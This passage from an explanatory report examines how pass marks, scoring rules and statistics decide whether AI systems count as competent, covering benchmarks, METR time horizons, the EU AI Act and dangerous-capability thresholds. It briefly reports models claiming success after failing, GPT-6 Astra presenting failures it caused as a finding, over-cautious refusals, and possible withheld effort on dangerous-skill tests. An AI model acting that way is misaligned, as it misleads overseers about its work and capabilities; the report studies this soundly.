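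One way to limit this problem is to make only the most important requirements compulsory. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that used 322 jobs human freelancers had already completed to clients' satisfaction. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. An AI system had to meet every critical criterion to complete a job.

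Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* uses a stricter rule for tasks that involve several business applications. A model passes only if its work satisfies every scored check, and partial credit only helps diagnose what went wrong. One reason for this is that models often report success when they have failed. In one analysis, this happened in 84% of GPT-5.4's failures, so a user who relied on the model's report would often not know that a step was missing.

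### Pass marks for everyday digital work

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 tasks, such as planning a trip or finding a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking. Many different answers can be acceptable, so people wrote the success criteria for each task in advance without specifying an answer. They divided each task into an average of about four components and described what would earn 1, 3 or 5 points on each.

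GPT-5.4 then did the scoring, using automatic checks and the web pages the agents cited. On a sample of 72 components, it agreed with two human judges about as closely as the judges agreed with each other (0.63 versus 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

To pass, an agent's work must score at least 85% overall, with no component below 3 out of 5. Work that earns 4 on every component scores 80% and fails. The minimum for each component prevents strong parts from making up for a very weak one. If a task has four equally weighted components, scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 average 85%, but the work fails because of the 2.

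Huang and colleagues recalculated the results with overall pass marks from 75% to 95%, keeping the minimum of 3 for each component. The table gives the share of tasks that selected models passed, and the share for all 19 combinations of model and agent software in the main ranking.

| Model | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 75% | 55% | 34% | 12% |
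| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82% | 74% | 55% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 68% | 49% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 43% | 30% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 47% | 30% | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 30% | 22% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| All 19 combinations | 54% | 44% | 32% | 18% | 7% |

Depending on the pass mark, a tester could report from the same work and the same scores that Opus 5.5 completes 86% of everyday tasks or 12%. The ranking of systems is much more stable. Agreement with the ranking at 85% is 0.94 or above for pass marks of 75%, 80% and 90%, and 0.87 for 95%, where 1 means an identical order. Some comparisons still change: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna pass equally many tasks at 75%, but Sol passes twice as many at 90%. The results are therefore stronger evidence of which systems are better than of whether any of them can do everyday digital work.

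The minimum for each component made little difference. Removing it would have added 5 passes among 1,463 attempts, and raising it from 3 to 4 would have lowered the overall pass rate from 31.7% to 28.8%. Work that reaches 85% overall rarely has a very weak component, so the compensatory 85% requirement decided nearly every case.

Some of the failures involved needs the user had not stated. In one task, a user asked for a quick check of the market before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. GPT-6 Sol mentioned that the property would have to be legally eligible but did not look up whether local rules allowed short-term rentals. A test of market knowledge alone would not have revealed this omission.

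A pass on this kind of work can also expire. When Huang and colleagues rescored one set of outputs 30 days later, the average score fell from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the web had changed.

### The standard expected of an employee

Epoch AI judges models by the standard it expects of its own employees and sets the pass mark at 100%. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would hand over a task only if the model's work met every requirement. The leading models averaged 65% in October, but they may have met mostly the easier requirements, so this score does not mean they could do 65% of the work unaided.

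In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Good work elsewhere in the experiment cannot make up for that, because a reader would draw a false conclusion.

In November, Hong reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's general capability index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The models rated their own output above better human work, so they could not have replaced the human graders, even though Kassab's models had closely matched the faculty panel.

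Other studies of real work use different minimums. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's work on the same freelance project. The system succeeds only if its work is at least as good. Some acceptable work could fail, since the professional may have done better than the client needed. An MIT study reported by Fortune (2026) used a lower standard and found that models often did the minimum that workplace tasks required but struggled to produce good work without human help. A system could meet that standard and fail the other two tests without any of the results being wrong.

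Epoch also removed chart-making from the test, and now partly automates it, because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt most of the time. The remaining tasks are ones that models still fail, so their average score may understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The decision also implies a lower threshold, since a model that succeeds most of the time can be worth using if an employee can quickly spot and redo a bad chart.

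## Measuring whether a system is above the threshold

Even after a panel of experts has set a pass mark, a test only estimates a system's true success rate, which is how often it would succeed over all the queries that a claim covers. A system just below the required rate can pass by chance, and one just above it can fail. Testers can calculate how often each error will happen.

### How many questions a test needs

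Suppose an employer wants to show that a system gets more than 90% of ten-digit sums right. At the usual 95% confidence level, the employer needs a result that a system with a true rate of only 90% would produce less than 5% of the time. Such a system gets 28 random sums in a row right 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row right 4.7% of the time, so the employer needs 29 correct answers in a row. Showing that the rate exceeds 99% takes 299 in a row. If the employer allows one mistake, the 90% threshold takes 46 sums instead of 29.

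This kind of test prevents most false passes but causes many false fails. A system with a true rate of 95% is above the employer's 90% threshold, yet it gets 29 sums in a row right only 23% of the time. Failing the test therefore does not show that a system's rate is below 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to expensive tests with few attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This result shows with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate on that network is above about 78%. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts were on the same one. Even so, a single success may be enough to alarm a security agency.

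Many tests have a fixed number of questions and a pass mark below 100%. The table shows how often such tests misclassify two systems when the required rate is 80%. One system has a true rate of 76% and should fail, and the other has a true rate of 84% and should pass.

| Test | 76% system passes | 84% system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, pass mark 80 | 21% | 11% |
| 100 questions, pass mark 85 | 2% | 54% |
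| 400 questions, pass mark 320 | 3% | 1% |

With a stricter pass mark, fewer systems below the threshold pass, but more systems above it fail. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error. However, if the threshold and the pass mark are both 80%, a system whose true success rate is exactly 80% will pass about half the time, no matter how many questions it answers.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

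A tester can often use fewer questions by checking the results as they come in. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for this in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. After each answer, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be for a system that answers 84% of questions correctly, and divides that by how probable they would be for a system that answers 76% correctly. A right answer multiplies this ratio by 0.84/0.76, or about 1.11, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. The tester passes the system if the ratio reaches 19 and fails it if the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of failing an 84% system, and the chance of passing a 76% system, to about 5% each.

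Thirty right answers in a row are enough to pass, and eight wrong answers in a row are enough to fail. The test takes 130 to 140 questions on average for either system, while an equally accurate fixed-length test needs roughly 270. A system close to 80% usually takes more than 200 questions because its results favour neither hypothesis for long.

The tester has to choose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose an employer knows that 29 successes in a row are good evidence of a rate above 90%, and keeps asking for sums until the system produces such a run. A system with a true rate of exactly 90% will always produce one eventually, after about 200 sums on average, so the run would not be evidence that the rate is above 90%.

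### Related questions and faulty ones

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. Many tests include several versions of the same question, and a model that gets one version wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. A common correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. If 100 questions come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. With a pass mark of 80, the 76% system would then pass roughly 30% of the time, and the 84% system would fail roughly 22%.

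The wording of the questions causes a similar problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that test makers usually write each question in only one way, although users would phrase it in many ways. A thousand sums that all begin "Calculate the following:" test only one wording of the prompt. Adding another thousand like them would narrow the error bars without showing how the system responds to other wordings.

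Adding more questions to a test does not correct faulty tasks or marking. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a review of ten popular tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), which found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. An agent that did nothing on those tasks and solved half of the others would score 69%.

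Some of these tests also use a language model to play the customer, and Caban reports that changing this model altered agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points. That is more than the gap between the 76% and 84% systems. A tester could ask enough questions to tell those two systems apart with near certainty and still reach the wrong verdict because of the simulated customer.

### One success or all of them

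When a system gets several tries at each question, the tester needs a rule for combining the results. Under "pass@k", one success in k tries is enough, while "pass^k" requires all k tries to succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the system passes a question with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k under pass@k and p^k under pass^k.

| Success rate on one try | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
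|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

Depending on the scoring rule and the number of tries, a developer could report 90% for a system that is usually wrong, and a stricter tester could report 43% for one that is usually right. Readers can't learn much from either figure unless the report states the rule and the number of tries.

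The right rule for scoring repeated attempts depends on how easily the user can check the answers. If checking is easy, as when software tests whether a program runs, one success in eight attempts may be enough. But if a user gets eight different payroll totals and cannot tell which is correct, it does not help to know that one of them probably is.

In practice, repeated tries at the same question are seldom independent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, runs each agent six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. With eight tries per task, it would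 succeed at least once on about two thirds of the tasks and every time on about one third. The table assumes independent tries, so its corresponding figures for a 50% success rate are 99.6% and 0.4%.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much results under the two rules can differ for current models. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged about 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries, four at each of four variants. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better, so their errors must have been concentrated in particular groups of questions.

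Weaker models' scores differ much more between the two rules. Kelly and colleagues compare 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to succeed every time. With a pass mark of 90%, the first rule would pass all 12, while the second would fail three or four of the best five, depending on how their scores were spread between 80.5% and 92.4%. The exam is a weak test of addition in particular, because only 3 of its 136 groups of questions test basic arithmetic.

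A system's score under one scoring rule does not determine its score under another. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five tries. Its single-try success rate could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed every try on the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it failed only one try in five on each of them. An employer would need the single-try results to know where in that range the rate falls.

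### Ability as a position on a scale of difficulty

A success rate also depends on how hard the questions are. A system that gets 95% of two-digit sums right may be worse at addition than one that gets 60% of twenty-digit sums right. Item response theory, which test makers developed for human examinations, deals with this by placing systems and questions on the same scale. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a common version of its formula:

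P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly. The number a, called the discrimination, determines how sharply P falls as questions get harder. When difficulty equals ability, P is 50% whatever the value of a.

To say how hard a task a system "can do", the tester also has to choose a required success rate, r. Rearranging the formula gives the difficulty at which the system succeeds at exactly that rate:

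b = θ − ln(r / (1 − r)) / a

When a is 1 and the required success rate is 50%, the hardest tasks a system counts as able to do have a difficulty equal to its ability. At a required rate of 10%, their difficulty is 2.2 units above its ability, and at 80% it is 1.4 units below. Suppose that each extra digit in an addition problem adds one unit of difficulty, and that a system has an ability of 10. The table shows the longest sums the system would count as able to do, first when its accuracy falls gradually with length and then when it falls steeply.

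| Required rate | Difficulty compared with ability (a = 1) | Longest sums, gradual fall (a = 1) | Longest sums, steep fall (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 higher | 12 digits | 10 digits |
| 50% | equal | 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 80% | 1.4 lower | 8 digits | 9 digits |
| 99% | 4.6 lower | 5 digits | 8 digits |

The choice of required rate matters most when accuracy falls gradually, and it can also change which of two systems is rated higher. At a required rate of 50%, a system with an ability of 9 and a steep fall in accuracy would get credit for 9-digit sums, while the gradual system with an ability of 10 would get credit for 10-digit sums. At 99%, the steep system would get credit for 7-digit sums and the gradual system for only 5-digit sums.

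### Scoring what a task demands

To use the formula, testers need to know how hard each question is. Traditionally, they estimate the difficulties and abilities together from the results of many test takers, so the scale depends on who took the test and under what conditions. *Measured or Real?* measured how consistently the same questions were hard for a given model when the prompt set-up changed. With one set-up, the reliability of these difficulties was never above 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-0.5B it was 0.36, and averaging over 32 set-ups raised it to 0.95.

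ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) measures a system's abilities without relying on other test takers. Its developers described increasing levels of demand for 18 features of a task, including the attention and reasoning it requires and how unusual it is. A language model uses these descriptions to rate each question. The researchers then plot a system's success rate against the level of each demand to profile its abilities. They follow the convention of item response theory and set each ability score at the level where the system succeeds half the time. This puts abilities and demands on the same scale, but it does not mean that a 50% success rate is good enough for any particular use.

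Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) summarises a study published in *Nature* in April. The researchers found that many tests measure abilities they were not designed to measure. They also argue that some disagreements about whether models can reason arise because tests demand different levels of reasoning. A model may reason well enough for one test but not for another, so a claim that it "can reason" should specify the level.

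The business school calls ADeLe's predictions for new tasks accurate but gives no figure. An accuracy figure would need a baseline, because if a model succeeds on 80% of new tasks, someone who predicts success every time will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the tasks. For setting a threshold, it is more useful to check whether the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which the method predicts a 70% chance of success.

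Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that success also depends on what they call propensities, such as a tendency to take risks or to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. More ability always helps in the standard formula, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For instance, a model that is too cautious refuses sums it could do, while one that is not cautious enough invents an answer when a digit is illegible. A tester would therefore have to set both a minimum and a maximum for such a propensity. They predicted success better using measurements of both ability and propensity than using either alone.

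### Difficulty measured in human time

METR uses a simpler scale, which measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, then fits a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

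tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both of METR's main figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at a required rate of 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, these two points determine the rest of it. It would credit GPT-5 with tasks of about 34 hours at 10% and about half a minute at 99%. Both figures are extrapolations, but they show how much the claim that a model "can do two-hour tasks" depends on the rate.

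METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Also, if one task in 50 is impossible because its author made a mistake, no agent can reach 99%, but the 50% figure will hardly change. The middle of the curve is the easiest part to measure, so 50% is a good choice for tracking progress, though a poor one for an employer who cannot accept half the work failing. METR also publishes the 80% figure and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

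Models have since improved a great deal. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart showed 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the 80% rate in early 2026.

These estimates become less precise when few tasks are hard enough to make the best models fail. METR (2026) put the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, and said it was wider for the newest models at the time. With a factor of two, a model with an estimated horizon of 4 hours could have a true horizon of anywhere from 2 to 8 hours. That is enough to show that the model is above a one-hour threshold, but not whether it is above a three-hour threshold. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026)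 that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### A 10% rate for security

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a much lower success rate, such as 10%. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, groups its tasks by difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and finds the level at which the curve crosses the rate it chose in advance. It describes this level as an intuitive marker of how difficult tasks can get while a model still has a reasonable ability to succeed. It accepts that a single number loses information, but says decision-makers often need one.

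A stronger reason to set a low required success rate, as with the biosecurity screen, is that an attacker can try again. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system, 22 independent tries give it a 90% chance of at least one success. The argument is weaker if the tries tend to fail for the same reason, or if a failed attack alerts the defenders. Even so, a required rate of 80% would exclude many tasks that a persistent attacker could complete.

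An attack usually requires several skills, and different combinations may be enough, so Irregular does not treat the resulting level as a measure of danger. A model counts as a risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. For example, Irregular says that skill at writing deceptive emails would not by itself enable a model to run an autonomous attack on a large company's network. The risk would change greatly if the model also had even basic skill at exploiting weaknesses and moving through the network.

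### Whether a score means anything by itself

Jo and Wilson argue that a test score is evidence of capability only if the tester states what capability is and how it produces answers. Most AI tests average the results, which implies that the score equals the system's true ability plus random error and that every question is equally informative. Item response theory makes different assumptions, so two models with the same score can have different abilities if they missed different questions.

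A third approach, cognitive diagnosis, treats each skill as something a test taker either has or lacks, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean when they say a system can or cannot add. A test taker who has the skill may still slip, and one who lacks it may still answer correctly by luck or by a shortcut. A single question can require more than one skill, as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction.

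Suppose a system gets eight out of ten four-digit sums right, and the tester thought beforehand that it was equally likely to have the skill or lack it. The tester assumes that a system that can add gets 5% of sums wrong. If a system that cannot add would get 20% right, the probability that this one can add is about 99.9%. But the program described earlier, which relies on stored two-digit sums, gets about half of four-digit sums right. If a system that cannot add is likely to work like that program, the probability is only 63%. The tester could reach a better estimate by checking which two sums the system missed, since that program fails only when a carry passes between blocks.

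Jo and Wilson's main concern is that all of these approaches were designed for people and treat errors as random. A model's errors often depend systematically on the wording, the settings or the earlier conversation. They therefore add a term for each of these influences and find that the same test results can support different conclusions under different assumptions. They argue that testers should say which theory they are using, but do not claim that any one theory is best.

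A tester sometimes needs very little theory. If a payroll office tests a system on sums drawn at random from its own work, with the same prompt and settings it will use every night, the score directly estimates how often the system will be right. The office does not need to know whether addition is a single ability or several. Jo and Wilson's argument is much stronger when someone uses a score to predict success on different tasks, as people do when they say that a model can reason or can do a day's work.

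### Hard for whom, and at what

All of these scales assume that tasks ranked as harder are also harder for the system. The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to this. The GPT-5 agent's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours ranged from certain success to certain failure, so something other than length must explain much of the difference. *Humanity's First Exam* includes easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, yet even the best models get some of its questions wrong. ADeLe's demand levels also reflect what people think is demanding, even though a language model applies them.

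A tester can check a difficulty scale by seeing whether the system's success rate falls steadily as the difficulty rises. If a model gets 90% of ten-digit sums right but only 60% of five-digit ones, the number of digits is not a good measure of difficulty for that model, and a claim that it adds "up to ten digits" would be misleading.

The human times depend on who did the work. METR's professionals were new to each task, like a freelancer or new employee, and someone who knew the project could have finished sooner. Naam contrasts METR's results with data from inside AI companies, where models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. He cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to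 ten times as fast as METR's workers, which could explain much of the gap. A factor of three or four would remain, perhaps because real tasks are less clearly specified and harder to grade.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In *Humanity's First Exam*, questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text questions.

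OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October, agents could complete an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those for starting the training, and 25% of those for writing the code that runs finished models. If the required success rate were 50%, a manager could delegate the monitoring but not the other two types of work.

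## Minimum competence in law and safety policy

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes a developer's legal duties depend on what its model can do. To count as a general-purpose AI model under the Act, a model must be general and "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Companies that offer such models in the EU must publish a summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act does not specify what counts as performing a task competently, or how many tasks make a wide range.

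### Computing power as a substitute for a test

Under a rule of thumb in one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages, regulators should consider a model general and competent if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose this criterion because it judged that listing the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do was not feasible, and because it wanted something small companies could check easily. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, and may also use test results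 in future.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The recital's threshold and the guidelines' threshold can give different results for the same model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes two of the Commission's examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. That is well above the recital's one billion parameters but below the Commission's 10²³ FLOP. The other model has only one billion parameters but was trained with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

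The Commission proposed 10²² FLOP in an earlier draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure tenfold because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and other non-commercial groups, which it did not think the law should cover. The change was based on a view about who should bear the duties, not on new evidence about what the smaller models could do.

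The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even though it generates text and might take 10²⁴ FLOP to train, because it does one narrow job. A model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks competently. A disputed case would therefore depend on the meaning of "competently", for which the Commission provides no test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

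The threshold affects many companies. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU left the definition unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria.

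### A proposal to measure competence directly

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, worked out how a regulator could test for competence instead of counting operations. They wrote as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their proposals are not EU policy. From a list of 14 abilities based partly on research into human intelligence, they chose four domains as a minimum:

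- **Attention and search:** focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** extracting meaning from language or other material, and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** using numbers and rules to solve problems, which includes addition.

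The tests leave out abilities such as moving through physical space because many demanding tasks do not need them, though someone else could defend a different selection. Before testing, the procedure excludes anything that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, such as a pocket calculator.

To decide whether a model performs competently in a domain, Burden and colleagues score it by the ADeLe demand level at which it succeeds half the time. They reject average accuracy on existing tests because the tests differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. When measuring one domain, they discard questions that demand more in another domain than the model's half-success level there. Otherwise, a model might fail an easy sum because a difficult legal text surrounds it, and the failure would wrongly lower its reasoning score.

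They also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 10 could do a task at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3, and so on. A few dozen people per question would be enough to calibrate the lower levels. Finding a single success at level 5 would take about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting specialists. The levels also depend on who is tested, so adding a column of figures would have a lower level if the researchers tested accountants than if they tested the general public.

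Comparing a model with the human average would avoid much of this work, but the average doesn't show how widely people's scores vary. Suppose people average 50% on each of two tests. On the first, everyone scores 50%, while on the second, scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A model that scores 37.5% on both tests reaches three quarters of the human average each time, but it does worse than everyone on the first test and better than more than a third of people on the second.

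### How the pass mark and the average affect the verdict

Burden and colleagues illustrated their method on 15 language models, of which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, scored highest. They averaged each model's domain scores in three ways. Strong domains can make up for weak ones most in the arithmetic mean, less in the geometric mean, and least in the harmonic mean. The table applies five pass marks to their published averages.

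| Pass mark | Models that pass | Lowest-scoring model to pass (arithmetic mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 of 15 | LLaMA-3.2-11B (2.63) |
| 3.0 | 8 of 15 | LLaMA-3.2-90B (3.63) |
| 3.5 | 8 of 15 | LLaMA-3.2-90B (3.63) |
| 4.0 | 4 of 15 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (4.13) |
| 4.5 | 1 of 15 | OpenAI o1 (5.33) |

Which models pass depends much more on the pass mark than on which average the regulator uses. At each of these marks, the same models pass under all three averages, because each model's scores were fairly even across domains. No model's three averages differed by more than 0.14.

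Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities but suggest that 4.0 matches what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. However, GPT-4o's published average is 3.90, so it would narrowly fail. A law on general-purpose models probably shouldn't exclude it, since people used it for tasks as varied as translation and programming. A LLaMA model with about one billion parameters averaged only 1.61, although a model of that size could satisfy the recital.

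If the levels matched the proposed human scale, a score of 4.0 would mean succeeding half the time on tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, which is far more than "competently" usually implies. But Burden and colleagues had not yet calibrated the levels against people, so nobody can say how a score of 4.0 compares with human ability.

A less balanced model shows when the choice of average matters. Suppose a model scores 4 in three domains and 1 in reasoning:

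Arithmetic mean = (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 3.25

Geometric mean = (4 × 4 × 4 × 1)^(1/4) = 2.83

Harmonic mean = 4 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2.29

With a pass mark of 2.5, the model passes on the first two averages and fails on the third. A second model that scores 3 in every domain averages 3 by all three methods, so it ranks below the uneven model on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two.

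A regulator could also count the domains in which a model reaches a minimum score. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three out of four. If the minimum is 4, the uneven model passes and the even one fails. Requiring at least 3 in all four domains reverses the result. The Act's phrase "a wide range" does not determine which model is more general. If the purpose is to cover models that many businesses might build on, there is a good case for including both, and a developer should not escape its duties just because its model reasons badly.

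### The OECD's levels

The OECD uses expert judgement to compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and manipulation of objects. On each scale, level 1 covers things AI has long been able to do, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. A system reaches a level if it shows most aspects of the capability described at that level "consistently and reliably".

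The rule allows some gaps in a system's abilities but requires reliable performance. In ratings of AI as of November 2024, the OECD's experts placed language models at the bottom of level 3 for language. The models sometimes invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along, but they met most of the other requirements. In vision, a few systems showed some level 4 abilities, but the experts kept the rating at 3 because the performance was not reliable enough.

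The "most aspects" criterion also allows systems with quite different skills to share a level. For social interaction, both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO were rated level 2. GPT-4o had a strong memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but could solve only much simpler problems. The rating is therefore of little help to someone who needs a system with a particular social skill.

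The scales are also inconsistent about how hard some failings are to fix. Systems stop inventing facts at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but they can critically evaluate knowledge, which should help prevent such inventions, at level 3 on the scale for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The OECD acknowledges the discrepancy. The 2024 placements are now mainly of historical interest because they describe GPT-4o and a preview of o1. The OECD planned to review the agents released in 2025 for its next edition.

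### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have gone further in quantifying competence for automated driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

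UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver. When a car moving into the lane ahead has drifted noticeably from the centre of its own lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking force then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the force of gravity, close to an emergency stop.

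These figures determine which collisions the model driver could avoid. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at a steady 40 km/h, the gap closes by about 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. The model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the automated car hit the other one after starting with a gap of 12 metres, it did worse than the model driver, but with a gap of 8 metres the model driver would have crashed as well.

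Testers can stage such manoeuvres on a track and examine many more in simulation. The automated car must avoid the collisions that the model driver would avoid, but it does not have to react as a person would. A similar standard for addition would list the kinds of sum a bookkeeper meets and state how often a careful bookkeeper gets each kind right.

A model of braking covers only part of driving, and judging the whole skill by its results takes a lot of evidence. Britain has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do better, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death. That would show only that the cars are safer than the average driver, and careful drivers presumably cause fewer deaths than average. Regulators therefore have to combine specific tests with data on less serious crashes and near misses, and with evidence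 about how the system works.

### Dangerous skills and the burden of proof

A company that sells payroll software wants to show that the software can add, but when the skill is dangerous, such as helping someone make a weapon, a developer usually wants to show that its model is below the threshold. The more harmful error is then a false fail, in which a model that has the skill fails the test.

The arithmetic for runs of successes also applies to runs of failures, so 299 failures in a row are evidence of a success rate below 1%. But even a 1% rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries, and the attacker may find better prompts and tools than the testers did. A low score may also reflect withheld effort.

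For these reasons, developers' safety frameworks can require action before anyone has shown that a model has the skill. In 2025, Anthropic's framework set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework that year set a similar threshold at giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Neither definition quantified "significantly" or "meaningful", so developers have as much room for judgement as European regulators have with "competently".

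When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not concluded that the model was above the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies treated their models as dangerous because they were uncertain about what the models could do. Uncertainty about whether a system can add drug doses should instead be a reason not to use it.

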